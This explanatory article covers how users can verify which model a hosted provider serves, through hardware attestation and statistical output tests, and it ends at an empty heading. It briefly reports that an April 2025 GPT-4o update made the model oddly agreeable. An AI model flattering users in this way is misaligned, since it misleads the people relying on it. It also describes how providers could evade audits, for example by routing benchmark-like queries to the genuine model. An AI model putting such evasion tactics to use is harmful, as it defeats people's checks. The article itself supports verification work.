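# Verifying which model serves a request: hardware attestation and statistical checks

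## What a user of a hosted model cannot see

A hosted language model runs on computers that its users don't own or control. Users reach it over the internet, through a chat website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and they choose and pay for it by name. They mostly have to trust what they are told about which model answers and who can read the text on the way. Engineers have two main ways to replace some of that trust with evidence. One is remote attestation, in which certain processors sign a statement of what software they are running. The other is statistical checks, which need no special hardware and estimate whether the answers look like the advertised model's. Cryptographers are working on a third way, a short mathematical proof that a given answer came from a given model.

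### From the app to the graphics processor and back

When someone uses an app that drafts letters, the app may add its own instructions to the request and send the whole text to a gateway, a company that passes requests on to the providers that run the models. One large gateway, OpenRouter, uses more than 60 providers. According to its documentation page *Provider Routing*, it compares each model's providers on actual price, speed, failure rate and a few other factors, then picks one at random, with the odds favoring those that compare best. If a request fails, the gateway sends it to another provider. Two identical requests sent a minute apart can therefore go to different companies in normal operation. A developer can require a particular provider or number format, although the listed formats include "unknown". By default, the gateway requires neither.

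The provider's software may put a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) before the text. It then splits everything into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large file of weights, which are numbers set during training. Graphics processors (GPUs) use the tokens and weights to compute a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice; at temperature 0, the software always picks the top-scoring token. The software adds the new token to the text, and the GPUs run again for the next one until the answer is complete. The answer then goes back through the gateway to the app.

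The customer supplies a string and gets text in return (*One Token Is Enough*, 2026), usually with a token count and a model name that the server filled in. Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. These carry much more information than the text alone, but they come from the same server. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, surveyed eleven services in March 2025. Four returned no log-probabilities, two returned them for only one token at each step, and the rest returned them for the top 5 or top 20 candidates.

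A user also learns little by asking the model what it is. Cai and colleagues put questions such as "Who are you?" to several open models, 500 times each. The models gave a family name and a developer at best. Direct questions about size or numerical precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. A one-line system prompt telling a model that it was Meta's LLaMA usually made the family name unreliable too.

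OpenAI's API attached a field called system_fingerprint to each reply to identify the configuration that had served it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these values over two months, sending the same prompt with the same settings from the same account every time. Each of the six model names they tried returned between 37 and 223 different values, and no single value accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's replies. This included names with a date in them, which users commonly treat as fixed versions. Changes to the weights, hardware or serving software could all produce this variation, and a user cannot tell which did. Even a constant value would have been only the provider's own claim about the configuration. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

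### Two honest runs that disagree

A user who has a reference copy, that is, a trusted copy of the advertised model, cannot settle the question by running the same prompt on it and comparing the two texts. At ordinary temperatures, random sampling can make the texts differ even when the models are identical, and they can still differ at temperature 0.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, although nobody had swapped or changed the model. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and the texts diverged from then on.

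The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A GPU handles many customers' requests in one batch, and its software chooses the order of additions partly by the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can alter the last digits of a user's scores.

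Batching a request with others usually doesn't change the text. Write g for the gap between the two highest scores when a request runs alone, and δ for the change that batching makes to that gap. The chosen token flips only if g + δ < 0, so the two candidates must have been nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared requests run alone with requests run in batches of 32, using a small model and 32,640 token choices. They found 62 flips, all at gaps below 0.05, a range that held only 4.3% of the choices. Flips also depended heavily on the number format. In a separate comparison on one type of GPU, they counted 320 flips in the 16-bit format bfloat16, 45 in the finer-grained float16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic. However, a single flip is enough to change the rest of a long answer.

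Changing the hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and found that always choosing the most likely token did not guarantee the same output across them. Thinking Machines did get 1,000 identical answers out of 1,000 by forcing the same order of additions at every batch size, but this was slower. A test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26.

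Nondeterminism is the usual word for these small differences between runs of the same model on the same input. Because of it, a mismatch with the reference copy does not prove that a provider is cheating, and any statistical check has to allow some tolerance. That tolerance makes cheating harder to detect, because the most common way to save money, quantization (storing the model's numbers at lower precision), also changes the outputs only slightly.

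### Four separate guarantees

People who ask whether they can trust a hosted model may have any of four things in mind:

- The advertised model produced the answer.
- The provider did the computation as specified, on the full prompt and with the settings the user asked for.
- Nobody else read the prompt or the answer.
- Nobody kept a copy afterwards.

One of these guarantees rarely implies another. A provider can run the right weights on a conversation after someone has cut its first ten messages. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways for such problems. It used scripted 25-turn conversations in which the user gave the model an identity and stated a preference, changed the preference midway, and asked about both near the end. When accessed directly from OpenAI, GPT-4o passed the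 check at turn 24 in all five runs. Through one gateway, only one run of five passed. The replies are consistent with two explanations. The gateway may have substituted a weaker model, which would break the guarantee about the model, or it may have silently dropped the early messages to save money, which would break the guarantee about the computation.

Privacy is even harder to check, because copying a prompt to disk does not change the answer. No test that looks only at answers can give evidence about who read the prompt or what anyone kept. An operator can also read requests without storing them, and a company can store encrypted records that its staff never open.

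Users mostly have to rely on providers' promises about data retention. Many providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to keep prompts or answers after serving them, and OpenRouter lets a developer restrict a request to endpoints that offer it. Such a request may also go to "Safety Retention" endpoints, which can keep prompts and responses to prevent abuse, unless the account's settings rule them out. The restriction also does not cover outside tools that the model may call. OpenRouter describes its labels for providers' data policies as its "best knowledge" and not a definitive source. Retention policies don't cover which model answers, so a provider could fully honour ZDR and still serve a model half the advertised size.

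### What counts as the same model

Researchers define "the same model" in quite different ways, which complicates the guarantee about the model, seemingly the simplest of the four.

The loosest definition of a model's identity comes from *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a hidden statistical mark in the short summaries of reasoning that some services show beside their answers. The paper defines identity as only the model's family and number of weights. Under this definition, a provider that drops from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones still serves the same model, and the paper studies such changes separately.

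Cai and colleagues use a strict definition of honesty. They call a provider honest if P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x, meaning that each possible answer y is exactly as likely from the service as from the specified model. An 8-bit copy of that model fails this test. Taken literally, the equation would also rule out many honest servers, because batching alone slightly changes the probabilities.

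*API-TAIL* (2026), an audit method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, replaces the single standard with a set of legitimate configurations. A provider passes if any of them could have produced its replies. The set includes a range of temperatures, a default system prompt and penalties on repeated words. The company included the penalties because the developer of one of the models appeared to apply one on its own service. For its tests, the company classed 26 real services as plain honest ones, which advertised 16-bit or 8-bit floating-point weights or stated no precision. It put 10 others in a separate group because they used 4-bit weights, documented their own system prompt or ignored the temperature the user had asked for.

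Zhang, Sun and colleagues count an 8-bit floating-point copy as the same model, as does TokenRhythm, but Cai and colleagues count it as a substitute. TokenRhythm is closer to Cai and colleagues on 4-bit copies, since it treats a service that runs one as a special case.

An audit's test can also detect changes that fall outside its definition of substitution. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) look for the substitution of cheaper base models. They exclude changes to temperature and decoding because a gateway that bills by the token earns nothing extra from them. Yet when they compared pairs of providers offering a model under the same name, their method flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which they attributed to quantization and differences in low-level GPU code. A user who took each flag to mean "a different model" would have been misled.

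A provider can also change a model without changing its name. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, users noticed that it had become oddly agreeable, and the company reversed the change within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis, who recount the episode, argue that a model name is a label for a whole configuration of weights, system prompts, safety filters, settings, serving software and hardware. Anyone relying on last month's safety evaluation needs most of that configuration to be unchanged.

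A researcher repeating a benchmark needs a stricter definition of substitution than someone drafting letters, but the natural standard for judging a provider's honesty is what it advertised. Serving 8-bit weights is a substitution if the provider advertised 16-bit weights, but not if it advertised 8-bit ones. A provider that lists only a model name and gives the precision as "unknown" has promised very little, so evidence that it kept its promise shows little about what it serves.

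### What providers substitute, and why

Substitution means serving a different model, or a changed version of the advertised one, under the advertised name. Cai and colleagues list four kinds of substitute: a smaller model of the same family (say, one with 8 billion weights instead of 70 billion), a quantized version, a model from another family (Mistral instead of Llama), and a fine-tuned variant, which has been trained further on other data.

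The savings can be large. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes of GPU memory. At 8 bits it takes up about 70, so the provider can serve it on fewer processors. A provider may also send requests to a less busy variant when another is overloaded, and some cases will be misconfigurations. *Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, mentions added functions, such as watermarking the text, as a further reason. The paper found that 11 of the 31 Llama services it tested in 2024 deviated from Meta's published weights.

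A provider does not have to substitute on every request, either. If it sends a fraction ε of them to a cheaper model, the customer's answers come from the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where P is the distribution of answers from the advertised model and R that of the substitute. At ε = 0.1 nine answers in ten are genuine, and no single answer shows which kind it is. Only a batch of them can reveal the mixture, and the smaller ε is, the bigger the batch has to be.

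### Three adversaries

How much evidence a user needs depends on whom they are worried about. A careless provider might load the wrong file, or move to a lower precision and forget to say so. Because it isn't trying to hide the change, it will handle test requests the same way as any others.

A provider that wants to save money without getting caught is a harder case. Cai and colleagues describe several of its options. It can substitute another model on only some requests, and on fewer when the traffic starts to look like an audit. It can keep a list of well-known benchmark questions and send those, along with close paraphrases, to the genuine model while ordinary customers get the cheaper one. It can also stop returning log-probabilities or other details an auditor might use. Ristea and Mavroudis describe another option, in which the provider tunes its new configuration until it matches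 the old one's answers to the questions a checker is likely to ask. Each option adds engineering costs or reduces the savings, so a provider of this type will stop when evasion costs more than it brings in.

The third adversary is an attacker who controls the machine. This could be the provider, one of its staff, the owner of the data centre, or an intruder with the same access. The attacker may want the prompts or the weights rather than to substitute another model, and can serve the right model at full precision, pass every statistical test, and still copy each conversation. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) were designed to protect against this attacker. A TEE is a part of the processor whose memory even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change.

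## The case for hardware attestation

Supporters of remote attestation want users to rely on a chip's signature instead of the provider's word. Before sending a prompt, the user's program checks a signed statement from the chip about the software the chip is running. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes the aim as writing a privacy policy into open source code and having the hardware certify that this code is running, so that nobody has to trust the provider. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from TEEs, makes the same case for model identity, saying its customers can verify on each request that they are getting a specific, unaltered set of weights.

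Hardware attestation has two advantages over testing outputs. It can rule out even occasional substitution without a batch of answers, because attested software that contains no code for switching models can't switch on any request. It also protects privacy, because the prompt is encrypted on its way to the TEE, where the machine's operator can't read it. Cryptographic methods could offer similar guarantees without trust in a chip maker, but *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for serving models from TEEs, describes their overheads as still impractical for large language models.

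### From start-up to a signed report

On an ordinary cloud machine, a program called the hypervisor divides the hardware among several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor, and whoever controls it, can read all their memory. In a TEE, the processor encrypts data before it reaches the memory chips, as Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). The hardware generates the encryption key and keeps it in registers that no software can read. The hypervisor still manages the memory but can read only ciphertext. It can also detect which addresses the software uses and when, so the protection isn't complete.

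The processor also has to switch off its debugging features, because an operator could use them to watch or alter a running program. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists breakpoints, traces and counters among these features.

Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single application and had little memory. The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, so a provider can run ordinary serving software inside one without rewriting it.

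Encryption keeps the operator out of the memory, but it would protect a program that forwards every prompt to the operator just as well. The user therefore needs to know which program is inside. At start-up, the machine hashes each stage of software (the firmware, the bootloader, the operating system's kernel) and adds the result to a special register. If m is the register's current value and s the next stage, the new value is

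m′ = H(m ‖ H(s)),

where H is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. Software can only extend the register in this way and cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a stage that has already run can't erase its own trace. Changing one byte in any stage changes the final value. That value is the measurement, although in practice a TEE may use several such registers.

A measurement is useful only if the user knows that real hardware produced it. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key, which certifies the keys that sign reports. A chain of certificates links those keys to the manufacturer's root certificate. Gloria Z points out that without this chain, a user would know only that some key had signed a hash.

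Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, write the signed report as

({d, …}, PCR, σ).

Here PCR stands for the measurement registers, σ for the signature, and d for extra data that the software inside the TEE can add before the chip signs. This data solves two problems. First, a provider could save a good report, change its software, and keep showing the old report. To prevent this, the user sends a random number, called a nonce, which must appear in d. Second, a genuine report doesn't protect a prompt if the user encrypts it with somebody else's key. The software therefore creates a pair of encryption keys inside the TEE and puts the public key in d. The private key stays inside, so only software with the reported measurement can decrypt what the user sends.

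A measurement is a long string of digits that becomes useful to the user when the provider publishes source code that other people can build to get the same measurement. Miller also describes keeping the certificates and code changes in public logs, so that an auditor can later check what ran on a given day. Somebody still has to read the code, because a matching measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe.

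### Why both chips need a report

GPUs are separate devices with their own memory, so a report from the main processor covers the virtual machine but not the GPU attached to it. If the operator attached a GPU running in its ordinary mode, the virtual machine's measurement could still be correct while the prompt, the answer and the weights were unencrypted in the GPU's memory. A GPU report alone would also be incomplete, because it doesn't cover the software on the main processor that decrypts the prompt and could log it.

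The H100 was NVIDIA's first GPU with a confidential computing mode. It has its own identity key, measured firmware and certificate chain. According to Gloria Z, the program that starts the protected virtual machine should fetch the GPU's attestation report. The CPU and GPU can then set up an encrypted connection, so that someone tapping the link between them gets only ciphertext. The virtual machine can also bundle both chips' reports for the user.

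If the published code refuses to start without a valid GPU report, a correct processor measurement also implies that the software checked the GPU's report. Putting the user's nonce in both reports prevents the provider from pairing a new processor report with an old GPU one. A shared nonce does not prove that the two chips are in the same machine. That also requires the virtual machine's encrypted connection to be with the GPU that signed the report.

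Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to arrange the chips. In the simplest, only the GPU can decrypt the data, and the main processor passes it along without being able to read it. In the second, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the data and encrypts it again for a TEE on the GPU. The third makes accelerators with no confidential mode of their own an extension of the main processor's TEE.

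Their paper doesn't cover the security of connections between GPUs working on one model, which is a large omission because the biggest models need many GPUs. Gloria Z also lists frontier models not fitting in a single TEE as a remaining difficulty.

### Binding the weights to the report

Even two good reports don't necessarily identify the model, because a measurement records how the machine started, and the serving software usually reads the weights from disk afterwards. A provider could start the published software and then give it a smaller model's files. Engineers can close this gap in two ways.

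The first is to put a hash of the weights into the measurement. Tinfoil does this with an open source tool called Modelwrap, which packs the model's files into a read-only disk image and divides it into 4-kilobyte blocks. The tool hashes every block, then hashes groups of those hashes repeatedly until one 32-byte value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last value is its root, which changes if any block changes.

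Modelwrap groups the hashes in sets of 128, the number of 32-byte hashes that fit in one 4-kilobyte block. The tree for a 140-gigabyte model, which has about 34 million blocks, therefore needs only four levels above the block hashes. The hashes take up about 1/128 the size of the model, which agrees with the 0.8% extra storage Tinfoil measured.

Tinfoil passes the root to the operating system's kernel as one of the start-up settings that the measurement covers. When the serving software reads a block, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block and checks it against the tree. If a single bit is wrong, the software gets an error instead of the data. The weights are still on disk when the chip measures the machine, but the measured root already limits the machine to accepting only those weights.

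A signature on the model file would give weaker protection than Modelwrap, which checks each block as the serving software reads it. The software could verify the signature after downloading the file, but a malicious hypervisor could then change the file on disk.

For an open model, anyone can download the same version from Hugging Face, the public site where developers share models, repeat the calculation and compare the root hashes. If the weights are secret, people outside the company can't check which model a hash belongs to, but a constant hash still shows that they are getting the same model as yesterday. GPT-4o's users could have seen from a change in the hash in April 2025 that the model had changed.

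The second way is to encrypt the weights and release the key only to an approved environment. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a keyserver that checks a machine's attestation before releasing decryption keys. This mainly protects the model's owner, who may want to run valuable weights on someone else's computers.

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published an open standard for such releases, the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists measurements of the software that may receive the key. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, sign it. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the exchange in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A machine requesting the key first receives a single-use challenge.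 It answers with a processor report and, if the policy requires one, a GPU report, tied to the challenge and to a temporary public key. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key to that temporary key. Someone who forwards another machine's report therefore gets a key they can't decrypt.

The standard also requires the machine to renew its permission regularly. If it fails, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

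The public demonstration tests much less than this. It uses artificial attestation evidence and a placeholder key, with no model and no TEE. In Siddique's run, the software released the key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. It also passed 91 test cases, none of which verified a GPU's signature. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The demonstration is therefore evidence that the decision rule works as written, but the evidence that the exchange works on real hardware comes from the company's own account.

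Releasing a decryption key to approved software is weaker evidence of which model is answering than measuring a hash of the weights. It shows that the software could decrypt the genuine weights, but not that it used them. To ensure that it did, the software's code must refuse to load any other weights.

### One session, check by check

Suppose a law firm's drafting program wants to send a contract to an open model that runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100. Researchers at Stanford built a prototype of such a session, which they describe in Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025). It exchanges temporary keys, verifies the hardware, encrypts and signs the messages, and runs the model inside the protected environment. With the weights included, a careful client program would make these checks:

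1. It generates a new nonce and looks for it in both reports. This rules out old reports that the provider has saved. Chutes' *Private inference*, the documentation of a live service, specifies a 32-byte nonce, which is far too long to guess.
2. It follows the certificates from the processor's signing key to Intel's root. This rules out a report that someone made up in ordinary software and signed with their own key.
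3. It checks the firmware version, the debugging setting and the lists of revoked keys. This rules out genuine chips with known weaknesses, as well as TEEs that the operator started in a mode that allows inspection.
4. It compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the published code. This rules out a modified version of the software, for example one with an added function that saves prompts.
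5. It compares the Merkle root in the measured settings with one that it, or someone it trusts, calculated from the public weights. This rules out the files of a smaller or more heavily quantized model.
6. It verifies the GPU's certificates and checks that confidential mode is on. This rules out an ordinary GPU whose memory the operator could read.
7. It takes the encryption key from the signed report and uses only that key for the prompt. This rules out an operator who shows a genuine report but substitutes their own key to read the contract.
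8. It verifies that each reply is authentic and belongs to this session. This rules out changes on the way back, including by a gateway, and the reuse of an earlier answer.

The program should send the contract only after the first seven checks have succeeded, because skipping one can make the others useless. Without the seventh, the client could correctly identify the software and the model and still send the contract to an eavesdropper. Chutes similarly warns developers that a program should not claim to have verified a report's signature when it has only read the report's fields.

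A user doesn't need a new report for each request if the private key never leaves the TEE and the software can't change after start-up. Every message the client encrypts to that key then goes to the same attested environment. New reports help when the provider restarts machines, or when a user wants a separate receipt for each answer.

All eight checks assume that the chip's keys are still secret and that the measured software has no exploitable bugs. Researchers have obtained keys through physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and attackers exploited a bug in the measured software at a provider in November 2026.

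### What the protection costs

Running a model in a GPU's confidential mode slows it only slightly. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data that moves between the main processor and the GPU, according to *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter* by Phala, a company that sells confidential computing services. A larger model does far more computation for each token, but the text going in and out stays the same size, so encryption adds proportionally less time. This fits Phala's own benchmarks, in which the slowdown was smaller for larger models and longer texts.

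Schnabl and colleagues ran their model on the main processor alone, in an Amazon TEE called a Nitro Enclave. The enclave made the model only about a tenth slower than it was on the same four processor cores without it. The lack of a GPU slowed it much more. On an ordinary L40S GPU, the same model at 16-bit precision generated 202 tokens a second, about 110 times as many.

| Source | Hardware | Model and load | Effect of the protection |
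|---|---|---|---|
| Hazy Research | H100 | Qwen-32B, inputs of about 8,000 tokens | just under 1% more latency |
| Phala | H100 and H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, Phi3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B | up to 99% of normal speed |
| Phala | GPU TEE | "typical" prompt sizes | under 7% less throughput |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Nitro Enclave, 4 processor cores | Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits, 500 prompts per benchmark | 1.84 tokens a second instead of 2.04 |
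| Tinfoil | fast solid-state disk | loading a model, with every block read from disk | about 80% longer to load |

Phala and Tinfoil sell the technology, and "up to 99%" describes Phala's best case. Hazy Research doesn't sell it, but its code is an unaudited prototype released for measuring latency, and its figure comes from long inputs, where the relative slowdown is smallest. The slowdown is likely to be larger for a service that answers many short questions with a small model. Tinfoil's extra loading time matters less, because a server typically loads its model once and then runs at full speed.

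Relative cost can be quite different from relative speed. In the test by Schnabl and colleagues, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of unprotected cores and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave cost more than the unprotected cores mostly because it required renting a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the ratio between the unprotected cores and the GPU.

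### Linking a safety evaluation to the served model

A safety evaluation helps users only if they get the model that the evaluators tested. *Attestable Audits* uses TEEs to verify that they do, even when the developer won't show its weights to the auditor and the auditor won't show its test questions to the developer.

The procedure has three steps. In the optional first step, the developer sends an encrypted model M to a TEE, which makes a quantized version M_q and publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the two models. This step helps when M is too big for the TEE that will run the audit.

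In the second step, the developer and the auditor each check a TEE's attestation and encrypt their material to its key. The developer sends the model, and the auditor sends the test code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents either side's code from interfering with the rest of the system. It releases one overall result, R, along with a signed statement that ties R to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

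In the third step, a TEE that serves users gets those statements from the log and includes them in its own attestation. It then loads the developer's model, computes its hash, and stops if the hash is wrong. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A user who gets a harmful answer could give that statement to a regulator as proof that the audited model produced it.

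The prototype ran three common benchmarks on the 4-bit Llama model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model in the enclave got 51.4% right, while the 16-bit version on the GPU got 58.9%. Rates of toxic output were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. The paper attributes the MMLU gap to the lower precision and a difference in context size. The gap still shows the weakness of the optional first step, because a signed statement can prove that M_q came from M but not that the two would get the same score. Users who are served the full model after an audit of the small one need another reason to believe that the result applies to the model they use.

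The prototype also requires everyone to trust Amazon, which makes the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This would make the result more reliable but the secrets less safe, because a leak from any one TEE would expose the weights or the questions.

### Adoption

Gloria Z lists Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil among the companies that already use this approach in production. In their designs, the user's software verifies a TEE's attestation and then opens an encrypted channel to the TEE. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a user's own device, and outsiders can inspect the software it runs.

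But Apple also designs the chips, so the signature that users rely on traces back to Apple. Amazon is in a similar position with Nitro. In these cases, attestation still makes it harder for an individual employee or an intruder to read prompts, but it doesn't involve an independent chip maker. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* adds that users also have to trust outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse.

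The leading AI developers started later. When Anthropic and Pattern Labs published their design in June 2025, Anthropic called it early research and did not promise a product. The planned system puts a small, rarely changed program called a loader in a protected virtual machine. The loader decrypts data, sends it to the accelerator and encrypts the results, while the rest of the serving software runs outside and can change often. Anthropic said the hardware features for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. In the meantime, it would rely on its cloud providers to secure their buildings and hypervisors, so users would have to rely on them too.

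Cohere, a Canadian AI company, began offering hardware attestation for AI inference on September 16, 2026. Its Model Vault service, which gives each customer a separate deployment, can now run on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere charged nothing extra for this at launch. It registers the expected hardware and software values with an Intel service, which compares them with those of each virtual machine as it starts. The company says that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens on every request or only at start-up. Cohere also plans to make the serving software open source. Until it does, customers can confirm that the approved software is running but can't read its code to check what it does with a prompt.

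OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside attested environments, which OpenAI's engineers shouldn't be able to look into. The company labels the feature an alpha, has given no date for a general release, and says it is adding suitable hardware. A companion system checks for abuse without storing customers' data. In a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues more generally that providers can use confidential computing and attestation to enforce safety rules without broad access to what users write.

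Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice have made TEEs a selling point, but they handle only a small share of the market. According to Miller, OpenRouter processes roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. It sent 40 to 75 billion of those to Phala, at most 0.3%, until that traffic stopped in November 2026 after a security incident.

Commercially available technology can still fall far short of strong assurance. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) takes a broader view and rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Fifteen rest on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. This rating measures only whether the technology exists, and Ansari assesses resistance to attack separately. These fifteen hold up against users of low or medium capability and against cooperative deployers, but none of the twenty is adequate against a deployer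 with the resources of a state.

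## The case for testing a service from outside

Most requests to language models still go to ordinary servers that can't produce an attestation report, so anyone who wants evidence about those services has to get it from their answers. An outside test sends a service normal requests and compares its answers with those of a reference. The provider needs no special hardware and doesn't have to agree to the test or know about it. A customer, a journalist or a regulator can run one, often for less than a dollar.

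Outside tests also measure what customers receive, including unintended faults. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). An attestation report would have correctly identified the software without revealing the bugs. Comparing the answers with those from the previous month might have exposed the problem.

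### Two sets of answers

Suppose an auditor prompts a reference copy of the model 100 times for a random number from 1 to 10, and 60 of the answers are 7. The service under test returns 7 in 40 of 100 answers. Language models are far from random at this task, so a high share of 7s is normal. The share also varies by chance from one batch to the next, so the auditor has to work out how often chance alone would produce a gap of 20 points.

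This is a two-sample test. It starts from the null hypothesis that P = Q, where P is the distribution of the reference copy's answers and Q that of the service's. If the hypothesis is true, the best estimate of the common share of 7s is 50%, from all 200 answers together. The gap between two batches of 100 then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.071, and

z = (0.60 − 0.40) / 0.071 ≈ 2.8.

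Luck produces a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in 200 tries, so p ≈ 0.005.

A permutation test gets almost the same result without a formula for the standard error. The auditor pools all 200 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and records the gap between the groups, then repeats this thousands of times. If both sets of answers came from the same distribution, the labels "reference" and "service" are arbitrary, and the real gap should look like a typical gap from a random split. In this case, only about 7 random splits in 1,000 give a gap of 20 points or more. The method works with any measure of difference, which makes it useful for comparing long texts.

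The auditor decides beforehand how small p must be to reject the null hypothesis. At a threshold of 0.05, the test raises a false alarm for one honest service in twenty. The test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. If the true shares are 60% and 40%, 100 answers from each side give a power of about 80% at that threshold. Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If the provider sent a tenth of its requests to a model that never says 7, the share would fall only from 60% to 54%, and the auditor would need over 1,000 answers from each side for the same power.

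A p-value of 0.005 justifies only the conclusion that the service and the reference copy answer this question with different frequencies. It isn't the probability that the provider is honest, and it doesn't identify the cause of the difference. A smaller model, quantization, a hidden system prompt or a temperature setting that the service ignores could each change the share of 7s. The auditor also can't show that any single reply is fake, because the genuine model could have given it too. A pass justifies even less, because it means only that the auditor found no difference with these prompts and this many answers.

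### Comparing whole paragraphs

Counting identical answers works for numbers, but two honest runs may never produce the same 50-token paragraph twice. In *Model Equality Testing*, the founding paper on this kind of audit, Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead. It requires a kernel, which is a function k that scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The MMD compares the average similarity within each set of answers with the average similarity between the sets:

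MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

Here y and y′ are independent answers from the reference copy, z and z′ are independent answers from the service, and E means the average. If P = Q, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. (Some papers use the name for the square root of this quantity.)

The simplest kernel is 1 when two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. *AgentProv* (2026), which tests AI agents by the tools they choose, uses a version of this kernel and shows that the squared distance then equals the sum of the squared differences between answer frequencies. If the auditor in the example above counts only "7" and "not 7", the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

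For paragraphs, Gao, Liang and Guestrin chose the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}.

The term 1{…} is 1 if the tokens at position i match and 0 if they don't. This measure is crude because one extra word near the start shifts every later token out of place. It also compares only how often each token appears at each position, so two models that combine the same tokens differently could have an MMD of zero. In practice, though, it needed fewer answers than any other measure tested in the paper.

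The paper's simulations used 25 prompts, each a 100-character fragment of a Wikipedia article in one of five languages. The models continued each fragment for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. The researchers compared five open models at full precision with copies they had watermarked or reduced to 16, 8 or 4 bits. With an average of ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its power was much lower against the 16-bit copies. The test also detected a Llama model that the researchers had trained further on computer code, although all the prompts came from Wikipedia.

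Swapping one model for another is easier to detect. The researchers compared 13 models in pairs and caught the swap every time, except between some members of the Llama family. They detected a swap between the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama-3.1 75% of the time. That exception matters because replacing a large model with a smaller version is one of the most obvious ways for a provider to save money.

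### One-word fingerprints

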